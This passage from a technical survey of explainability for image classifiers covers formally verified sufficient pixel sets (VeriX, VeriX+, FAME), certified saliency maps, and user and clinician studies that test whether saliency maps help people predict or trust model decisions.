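EVA can also produce maps that show the direction of a change. The user picks a target class, for example "9" for an image of a 4, and calculates the overlap with that class only. The user then makes one EVA map in which pixels can only get brighter, $\phi^{+}$, and another in which they can only get darker, $\phi^{-}$. The final map is the difference:

$$\phi_u = \phi_u^{+} - \phi_u^{-}$$

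Fel and colleagues draw these maps for MNIST digits. Red marks places where adding a stroke would push the network towards the target class, and blue marks places where removing one would. If the target class is 9, we would expect a 4 with an open top to have red across the gap, since a stroke there would turn it into a 9. An ordinary map could highlight the same gap without showing whether the network was responding to a stroke or to the absence of one.

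This version separates the stripe and brightness models without any limit on pixel values. With the rival class as the target and a radius of 0.3, the maps are

$$\text{Stripe: } \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & 0.15 \\ -0.15 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Brightness: } \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & -0.15 \\ -0.15 & -0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The way to overturn the stripe detector's prediction is to darken the left column and brighten the right one. For the brightness meter, it is to darken everything. The signed gradient already showed this, and for weighted sums like these the targeted map is the gradient multiplied by −0.3. In a real network the two can differ, because the targeted map covers every change up to the radius, while the gradient covers only tiny ones.

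Considering brighter and darker changes separately misses failures that require both. The stripe detector's score never falls below 0.7 if pixels can only get brighter, or if they can only get darker. Its prediction fails only when some pixels get brighter while others get darker, a case neither map covers. Moving a stroke sideways is one such change, because it erases the stroke in one place and draws it in another.

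The subtraction can also hide important pixels. Suppose the score drops by 0.15 whether a pixel gets brighter or darker, because the score is highest at that exact shade of grey. Then $\phi^{+}$ and $\phi^{-}$ are both 0.15, and the final map shows 0. Showing the two maps side by side would avoid this. The signs in these two maps aren't certified either, because each map is a difference between two upper bounds.

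The evidence for these maps consists of example images. Fel and colleagues describe the maps as easy for people to understand, but they did not test this with users. The examples also come from a dataset of bright strokes on a dark background, where a pixel's brightness nearly matches its content. Brightness is a poorer guide to content in photographs, so a map like this would leave the role of a fox's ear shape as unclear as the signed gradient does.

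## Can a set of pixels be proved enough for a prediction?

EVA starts from verified bounds, but its ranking of regions comes without a guarantee. Another family of methods gives up the ranking and looks for sufficient pixel sets, which the literature calls abductive explanations. Let $x$ be the image, $c$ its predicted class and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed per pixel. A set $F$ of fixed pixels is sufficient if the model assigns class $c$ to every image $x'$ that satisfies

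$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in F, \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin F$$

The set of all pixels is always sufficient, because nothing is left to change, so researchers look for small sets. Boumazouza and colleagues call any sufficient set a weak explanation. A sufficient set is minimal if letting any one of its pixels change would remove the guarantee, and minimum if no sufficient set is smaller. In their example with three inputs, fixing the second and third guarantees the class but fixing either one alone does not, so the pair is minimal. It isn't minimum, because fixing the first input alone is also enough.

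### One pixel at a time

The standard way to find a minimal set is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. At each step it frees one more pixel and uses a verifier to check whether any allowed change to the free pixels can alter the prediction. If none can, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it permanently. One pass is enough, because a pixel that fails the check would also fail later, when more pixels are free.

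In the stripe and brightness example, let each pixel again change by up to 0.3 with no limit on its value, and let the rival class again score 0.5. Each free pixel can then lower either model's score of 1 by 0.15. From left to right and top to bottom, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Pixel freed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (white) | 0.85 | Stays free |
| Top right (black) | 0.70 | Stays free |
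| Bottom left (white) | 0.55 | Stays free |
| Bottom right (black) | 0.40 | Fixed again |

The answer is the bottom right pixel, which is black. The reverse order would give the top left pixel, which is white. Any single pixel is sufficient and the empty set is not, so each of the four pixels is a minimal set and also a minimum one. The steps are identical for the stripe detector and the brightness meter, because their weights differ only in sign. The proof is valid for both models, but the set doesn't show which property either one responds to.

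*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out that different minimal sets of pixels can each justify the same prediction, so pixels outside one set may still be important. In the four-pixel example, the three free pixels matter exactly as much as the fixed one.

The failed check in the last row gives more information than the set itself. When a verifier finds that a prediction can change, it can return an altered image as proof. For the stripe detector, both pixels in the right column must be at least 0.1 brighter in any such image, because the other three pixels can lower the score by only 0.45 in total. For the brightness meter, they must be at least 0.1 darker, so the counterexamples distinguish the two models. In a real network, though, a counterexample within a small radius may look like faint noise, with no property a person could name.

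*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) accepts that a sufficient set of pixels is a correct explanation but calls its interpretability "questionable". It defines sufficient sets over a network's internal features instead. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses concepts instead of pixels.

### Why pixels can't be freed independently

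Checking every pixel separately and freeing all those that pass would be faster, but it can produce a false guarantee. In the dog photograph where either ear is enough for the prediction, freeing one ear cannot change the prediction, but freeing both can. The deletion algorithm avoids this error because it keeps the left ear free while checking the right one.

Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the opposite step, fixing many pixels at once, is safe. Suppose some pixels are already free and the verifier finds that freeing the muzzle as well would let the prediction change. Freeing more pixels can't undo that, so the muzzle has to stay fixed. A program can therefore run many of these checks at once and fix every pixel that fails.

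### VeriX and VeriX+

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to image networks, using an exact verifier called Marabou. It orders the pixels with a simple form of occlusion, setting each one to zero or inverting it and measuring how much the model's confidence changes. It then frees the least sensitive pixels first. The order affects which pixels remain in the set and how many, but not whether the proof is valid.

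On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with changes of up to 5 per cent, the average set had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. Testing the pixels in a random order gave 294 pixels. On traffic signs of 1,024 pixels, with changes of only 0.5 per cent, the average set had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. A faster verifier based on bounds alone took 106 seconds per digit, but the average set grew to 331 pixels, because the algorithm has to keep any pixel that the verifier can't prove unnecessary. Such a set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

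The digit sets included many black background pixels. For a handwritten "1", Wu and colleagues marked the background pixels for which the network read the counterexamples as an 8, a 5 or a 2. The network's prediction depended partly on those places having no strokes. Occlusion with a black baseline would have given all these pixels a score of zero.

They also tested Anchors, a method that picks image segments and uses sampling to check that they are nearly sufficient for the prediction. They pasted each of 100 digit explanations onto up to 1,000 other images from the same dataset. The prediction stayed the same in every paste for only 37 of the digit explanations, and for 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations. The comparison favours VeriX somewhat, since its own guarantee covers only small changes, not a completely new background.

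*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces VeriX+, which improves both the order in which pixels are tested and the search. VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary within the radius, computes a verified lower bound on the predicted class's score, and puts the pixels with the highest bounds first. The search then tries to free half of the pixels in a single check and splits the group only if the check fails. The table gives the average number of fixed pixels and the time per image for each network. The radius was 5 per cent for digits and 1 per cent for the other two datasets.

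| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

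These networks are tiny. The fully connected one for digits has two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and the traffic sign networks distinguish only ten kinds of sign. Even so, about half the pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph had to stay fixed to guarantee the prediction when the others could change by only 1 per cent. A set that large does little to narrow down which pixels matter.

The size of the set can still help detect wrong predictions. For the fully connected digit network, sets averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used set size and the network's confidence distinguished wrong predictions from correct ones with 82 per cent accuracy, on a sample in which half were wrong. Wu and colleagues leave open whether people find the sets themselves useful.

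### Merging neurons

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the computation needed for each check by shrinking the network. They merge neurons that behave alike and account for the error, so the smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, it is also sufficient for the original.

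In the paper's simplified example with three inputs, fixing the second and third puts the merged network's score for the winning class between 31 and 59 and the losing class's score between 12 and 28. The ranges don't overlap, so the set is sufficient. With only the third input fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting one merged neuron narrows them to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the third input alone is enough. When a check fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes, the pixel stays fixed; otherwise, the algorithm makes the merged network slightly larger and tries again.

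This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 for traffic signs, which is still almost three hours per sign. The algorithm reaches the same set as ordinary deletion when there is no time limit. When limited to 100 seconds per digit, it narrowed the set to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for ordinary deletion.

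### FAME

FAME, the method that Boumazouza and colleagues published in March 2026, frees pixels in batches without a fixed order. It uses linear bounds to calculate how much each pixel could help each rival class. Let $b_k$ be the bound on rival $k$'s lead over the predicted class when no pixel changes, which is normally negative, and let $c_{kj}$ be the most that pixel $j$ can add to it. A batch $A$ is safe to free if

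$$b_k + \sum_{j \in A} c_{kj} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival } k$$

In the four-pixel example, the rival starts 0.5 behind, so the budget is 0.5. Each pixel can add 0.15, so three pixels fit within the budget at 0.45, but four exceed it at 0.6. Each additional rival adds another budget. In an example from the paper, the budgets are 10 and 20, and three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). FAME finds the largest share of any budget that each pixel would use, then first frees the pixel for which that share is smallest. This is the third pixel, at 3/10. The first pixel can also be freed, for a total of (5, 11), but the second stays fixed because it would bring the first total to 12, over the budget of 10. Adding up the worst effects of all the pixels in a batch prevents the mistake with the dog's ears.

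The bounds are loose if every pixel can vary at once, so FAME computes them assuming that only a limited number of further pixels change, frees a batch no larger than that number, and repeats the calculation. An exact verifier can then shrink the result to a minimal set. Without that step, the set is minimal only relative to the bounds, since a tighter verifier might free more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ alone with FAME followed by VeriX+, on four of the networks from the VeriX+ paper:

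| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The FAME paper describes its sets as consistently smaller, but the set for the third network is larger. VeriX+ also did much better on digits in its own paper, where its sets had 180 and 101 pixels at the same radius, fewer than FAME's sets here. The two papers may have used different images or settings. FAME's gain in speed is therefore better supported than its reduction in set size.

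The largest network explained with FAME was ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional layers. It had already been trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, and the explanations allowed changes of the same size. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed between five and six of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, leaving a sufficient set of 548, and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor.

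For the full procedure, however, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels, which leaves 783 fixed. This procedure adds a final check that can free more pixels but never fix one again, so it can't free fewer pixels on the same images. Either the two averages cover different images or settings, or one of them is wrong. By either average, more than half of the image had to stay fixed.

Boumazouza and colleagues' criticism of hybrid methods is fair for EVA's ImageNet version, where a negative overlap doesn't prove that a region is sufficient. FAME also combines tools, including attacks that search for counterexamples, but uses each only for what it can prove. A successful attack proves that a pixel must stay fixed. FAME never frees a pixel because an attack failed, since the failure proves nothing.

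### Minimum sets and larger networks

None of these methods guarantees a minimum set. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, explain that finding one for a general network can require an exponential number of verification queries. The task is much easier if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one input. The stripe and brightness models have this form, so freeing the least harmful pixels first always gives a minimum set. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the task is hard again if each function can depend on a few inputs together, even if that number has a fixed limit.

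They avoid this problem by using a stricter condition, which lets a shared input take a different value in each function. Suppose one function contributes −2 when a shared input is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and another contributes 3 and −2 for the same values. The true total is 1 in both cases, so the input can safely be left free. Under the stricter condition, both functions can contribute −2 at once, for a total of −4, so the input has to stay fixed. The resulting set of fixed inputs is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

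The other obstacle is that verification queries do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). Running time also grows with the number of pixels. VeriX needed about 0.22 seconds per pixel for its digit network. At that speed, a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 50,176 pixels, would take about three hours, and each check on an ImageNet network would take far longer than 0.22 seconds.

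### Certifying the map

Guarantees for ImageNet networks are possible if they cover something easier to prove. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify that a simplified saliency map stays the same when the image changes slightly. They add random noise to the image 100 times and make a map of each copy. In each map they mark the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel gets a certified label if it would have that label in more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies, and no label otherwise. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the certified radius is

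$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee has a confidence of 99.9 per cent, because it rests on 100 samples.

The certificate covers only the smoothed map of important and unimportant pixels. The original heatmap can still change a lot within the same radius. The radius is also very small, because it limits the total (Euclidean) change to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph alters each by about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one step on the usual brightness scale.

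The method only needs to produce maps, so it works with any network and any attribution method. Anani and colleagues applied it to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, using 100 photographs. In the pixel-level maps, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the network layer by layer. Integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels.

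A certified map can still be wrong about the model. When Anani and colleagues applied the plain gradient and guided backpropagation to the last layer of a ResNet-18 network, both methods had many certified pixels because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Yet both methods were no better than chance at finding the right photograph in a grid of four.

The certificate doesn't show what a model responds to in the pixels either. In the stripe and brightness example, noise of 0.15 almost never lifts a black pixel's occlusion score above a white pixel's. With $K$ at 50, the method certifies the left column as important and the right column as unimportant for both models.

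### Guarantees from random samples

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a prediction made from only the selected segments of an image stays the same when more segments are revealed. In one photograph of a loggerhead turtle, the segments that LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to recognise the animal, but revealing three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

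Earlier work guaranteed that no small addition could change the prediction, but only for a smoothed classifier that averages the original's outputs over many randomly masked images. Jin and colleagues keep the original classifier and estimate its stability rate, the share of all additions of up to $r$ segments that leave the prediction unchanged. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1 - \delta$, they need

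$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of at most 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence takes 1,060 runs of the model, however large the network is.

A set of pixels can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. Suppose 60 segments are hidden, and restoring one particular segment always changes the prediction. Only about 5 per cent of the possible additions of up to three segments include that segment, so the stability rate is 95 per cent. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for "hard" stability when every sample preserves the prediction. With 459 samples, it gives 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the additions would change the prediction. Unlike a verified bound, it can't rule out that one of them does.

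### What the guarantees depend on

Most of these methods prove that a set of pixels is sufficient only when the other pixels change slightly. If the proof allowed the other pixels to take any value, the set would contain everything the model needs for the prediction. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them. If each of the other pixels can change by only 1 per cent, the snow still looks like snow in every image the proof covers. A proof that some pixels on the wolf are sufficient therefore doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a wolf on grass.

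Changing the perturbation set can also change the answer, even at the same radius. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the brightness meter's minimum set is empty, while the stripe detector still needs one fixed pixel. Limits on individual pixels also leave out most of the changes photographs undergo in practice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such limits are unlikely to cover rotating the image or shifting it sideways.

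The size of the set depends on the radius. Without limits on pixel values, both four-pixel models need no fixed pixels at a radius of 0.2, one at 0.3 and two at 0.4. For a handwritten "0", Wu and colleagues found that every pixel became free at a radius of 1 per cent, so the set was empty. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest radius at which it can be free. This produces a kind of heatmap again, but the user has to read it as a series of separate proofs.

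The proof usually establishes that the predicted class keeps the highest score, though that score may still fall almost to the rival's. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate does not show whether the prediction is correct or whether someone has already tampered with the image. For models that output a number, the user must choose how much the output may change. Wu and colleagues did this for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The pixel sets included bare tarmac as well as painted lines, which they attribute to the network having to detect where the centre line is absent.

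The proof also applies only to the exact weights the verifier analysed. Suppose retraining shrinks every weight in the stripe detector from 0.5 to 0.45. The detector still scores the image at 0.9. But with one pixel fixed, changes of up to 0.3 in the other three can now lower the score to 0.495, below the rival's 0.5, so a single pixel is no longer sufficient. An engineer who relies on a sufficient set has to rerun the verification after every update to the network.

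## Do saliency maps help people predict a model's decisions?

If saliency maps explain a model, people who have studied them should be better at predicting its answers for new images. Experiments show that maps can help when a model relies on an unexpected part of the image, such as the background. The maps have mostly failed to help people understand why a model confuses two classes that look alike.

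### Training with maps, testing without them

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant studied one model that sorted photographs into two classes. In each of three sessions, they saw five photographs with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's answers for seven new ones. They could look back at the five examples during the test, so the test didn't depend much on memory.

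Six of the eight groups of participants also saw saliency maps of the training photographs, with a different attribution method for each group. A baseline group saw no maps. A control group saw heatmaps of whatever stood out visually in each photograph, computed without using the model. The control was necessary because any heatmap might make people look at the photographs more carefully. Each participant was in only one group, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one condition to another.

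During the tests, no group saw maps of the new photographs, because a map can reveal the model's prediction. For example, if a method turned the whole image red whenever the model predicted "wolf" and blue whenever it predicted "husky", people could predict the model's decisions perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

Another risk was that participants would just name the animal they saw, which is a good way to predict an accurate model. For the two tasks with animals, Colin and colleagues therefore chose photographs so that the model misclassified half of them. Someone who always named the right animal would then predict the model correctly only 50 per cent of the time.

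They also excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or a question whose answer was still on the screen. This left 723 people, or about 30 per group for each task, so the results apply to attentive participants.

To measure how much the maps helped, Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of people who had trained with maps by the accuracy of people who had trained without them. Let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the guess of a participant who has studied $K$ examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ the guess of a participant who has studied the same examples without maps. Then

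$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

The overall utility is the area under the curve of these ratios. The published scores match a simple average of the three ratios to within 0.01. For example, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves correctly predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the model's answers in the three tests, while the baseline group predicted 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average to a utility of 1.34.

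### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The table shows the utility of each kind of map for the three tasks. A score above 1 means the maps helped, and bold marks scores significantly better than the baseline.

| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
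| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (no link to the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

As in the original experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the husky and wolf classifier relied on the background. Three kinds of saliency map helped people discover this. For the leaf task, Colin and colleagues picked two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by overall shape. The maps drew attention to the veins and edges, which untrained people might not have thought to examine.

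The model was a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No saliency map helped people predict its decisions about the foxes, and the differences between the eight groups were small enough to be due to chance.

The smaller gains on leaves aren't directly comparable with those on huskies and wolves, because the baseline group already predicted 70 to 79 per cent of the model's answers for leaves. Even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only about 1.33 for leaves, compared with about 1.63 for huskies and wolves.

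The best method also depended on the task. The plain gradient tied for last of the six methods on the husky task and for first on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that its speckle breaks up a large area such as a snowy background but does little harm when the evidence is as fine as a leaf vein. Grad-CAM and occlusion maps have the opposite problem of being too coarse to pick out a vein. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both tasks.

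### Three possible reasons for the failure on foxes

Colin and colleagues first checked whether the fox maps were less faithful than the others. They compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score and found no pattern that could explain why the fox maps didn't help. On the two tasks where maps did help, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Insertion and μFidelity didn't predict usefulness any better.

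This is a good reason not to choose a map for human users by its deletion score. Faithfulness may still matter, because these scores measure it imperfectly. The control maps, which had no connection to the model, didn't significantly help on any task. A map probably needs some connection to the model to be useful, but a faithful map can still leave out what people need to know.

Next, they considered whether the fox maps were too complicated to read. They estimated each map's visual complexity from how far it could be compressed as a JPEG file, since simpler pictures compress further. For huskies and wolves, simpler maps were clearly more useful. The results for leaves were inconclusive, and the fox maps were not complex enough to explain why they failed.

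The remaining explanation was that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked too similar. Colin and colleagues cut out the patches that each method ranked highest and compared them between the two classes. They used LPIPS, which approximates human judgements of visual similarity, converted so that a score of 1 means identical patches. The scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation between similarity and utility is about −0.75, calculated from the published figures.

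This fits the argument that saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what the model detects there. People can see for themselves that one class's patches show snow and the other's show grass, but they can't tell from patches of two similar foxes which feature mattered.

The support is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the 18 points come from only three tasks, which also differed in their images, networks and difficulty. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, but in their own results, integrated gradients still helped significantly on leaves with a similarity score of 0.411, which was higher than any method's score on foxes.

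They also looked for explanations after the maps had failed, and no participant received the missing information. A direct test would be to tell one group which property of the foxes mattered and check whether their predictions improved. Without such a group, it remains possible that the network's errors follow no rule a person could learn from 15 photographs, whatever explanation they were given.

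Contrastive maps, which explain why a model chose one class over another, might also have helped. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes them from maps that explain a single class, the only kind Colin and colleagues tested. A map of why the network chose "kit fox" over "red fox" would leave out evidence that counts equally for both, though it would still show only a location.

### Guessing the wrong label

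An earlier study found that saliency maps made people worse at identifying a model's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick the label it had given from five options. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph, made with three methods. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81 per cent without maps and 73 per cent with them. The second experiment was better controlled, with the same photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 73 per cent without maps and 63 per cent with them.

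In the second experiment, the maps reduced people's accuracy most in two situations. Accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent when the classifier had confused similar-looking things, which is consistent with the fox result. It fell from 59 to 41 per cent when the background had caused the classifier's error, although maps helped people discover this kind of error in the husky and wolf task.

Differences in design may explain why the two experiments conflict. Colin's participants saw 15 examples of a model following one rule, so they could notice that the highlights kept falling on the background. Shen and Huang's workers had to explain isolated errors by a classifier with 1,000 classes. The four other options were also random ImageNet labels, so the answer was easy to guess without knowing anything about the model. If a photograph shows a bathroom and only one option relates to bathrooms, "shower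 curtain" is the obvious guess, and five heatmaps can only distract from it. The second experiment also included just 18 photographs with background errors, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

### Belief in wrong predictions

People may also take a map as evidence that the model is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, several using photographs of birds that only an expert could identify. In one study, participants saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

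In a harder task, participants saw four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, one for each of four possible species, without the species' names. They picked the map for the true species 71.2 per cent of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4 per cent of the time when it had not. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

Kim and colleagues asked participants which of four species the model had predicted. Participants were right for 69.2 per cent of the model's correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones, so the maps gave some clue to the prediction even when they didn't reveal that it was wrong. The study had no group without maps, because the four options would have been indistinguishable without names or maps. It therefore shows that people can do better than chance with maps, but not how much the maps add to what people could work out from the photograph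 and the species' names.

Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a classifier that adds up the values in a heatmap for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. In principle, a person can identify the prediction by picking the map with the most red. Participants identified 50.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 30.0 per cent of the wrong ones, so even a map that accounts for the whole score can be hard to read by eye.

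Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. But they accepted so many wrong predictions that their preference is poor evidence that the explanations helped them.

### Results across 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a baseline with no explanation. Among those 47 studies, 26 found some benefit, 33 found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, and 14 found some harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report several outcomes. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

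How much saliency maps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to detect that a model relied on the wrong evidence. For example, maps helped people recognise a misleading association in the training data, but not wrong labels or a network whose weights had been reset. Even in this kind of task, some professional developers found an apparent problem in a few maps and then stopped looking for others.

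None of the studies that asked people to predict a model's answers found a consistent benefit from saliency maps. Müller also found that maps did not help people understand why a model misclassified images, but based this conclusion on only three publications, including Colin's and Shen and Huang's. People did better when studies combined maps with information about what the model had detected than they did with maps alone. This supports the argument about missing content more directly than the correlation with similarity does.

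People's judgements can also depend on the map's visual style. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps matched an object in a photograph. Their answers differed between heatmaps, contour lines and simple masks. They were also more willing to accept a map that extended beyond the object than one that missed part of it. Someone might therefore judge the same model differently if only the display changed.

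Some recent papers on attribution methods include user studies but don't test whether people can predict the model's decisions. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants identified an object from its highlighted parts and chose the clearest map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer. It asked 200 people which of two objects in a photograph the model was focusing on. But people can answer that from the highlighted location alone, so the study doesn't test the situation in which maps failed.

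### Doctors

Studies with doctors usually measure whether saliency maps improve diagnosis, not whether they help doctors understand the model. A highlighted region could help a doctor notice a lesion without showing how the network recognised it, and understanding the network well might not change the doctor's diagnosis.

The fairest comparison is between a prediction with a map and the same prediction without one. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with a prediction and 88.5 per cent with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the measured benefit, and the further increase with the map was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 emergency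 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

The review covers 51 studies with clinicians. Its overall results are more favourable, with 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions reporting a positive effect. But Ud Din and colleagues cite the study of neurosurgeons as an example of a positive result, although the map itself made no significant difference. They also rate only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies of breast imaging and found that few tested explanations with the people who read the scans.

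Highlighting may help less experienced X-ray readers more. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that annotated chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians, while radiologists improved only slightly. Euronews (2024) reports that in a later study with 220 physicians, highlighted areas improved accuracy and saved time when the AI's advice was correct. But according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, the physicians also trusted highlighted advice more quickly whether or not it was correct.

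A 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane suggests the opposite. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had secretly changed 30 per cent of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a changed recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1 per cent of cases without maps and 17.8 per cent with them.

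This suggests that maps can make doctors more sceptical, but the study's design allows other explanations. The radiologists saw the maps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice, though at least a month passed between rounds. The researchers also changed the recommendations by hand. If the maps still reflected the model's original output, they could have contradicted the false recommendations, which maps of real errors would not do.

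The order of viewing is also a problem in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent when they saw Grad-CAM maps, but they had already looked at every scan once without them. The evidence is stronger in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent with predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when they also saw explanations, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. The explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result may not apply to ordinary saliency maps.

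Experts can sometimes use their own knowledge to fill in what a map leaves out. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a network correctly identified Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, from a photograph of a face, and the map highlighted the area around the eyes. A medical expert said that the map helped to emphasise the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The expert knew from training which feature to look for. The network might have responded to the slant, the eyelids or the distance between the eyes, and the map could have looked the same in each case.

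## Can concept-based explanations supply the missing content?

Concept-based methods are meant to extract from the model the kind of information that the Noonan syndrome expert supplied from training. They search the model's internal activations for concepts, which are directions or components that seem to represent recognisable visual properties, and show people what each one responds to. In an experiment comparing concepts with saliency maps, concepts worked better than any map when a classifier relied on the background, but they didn't help people predict how a network would label foxes.

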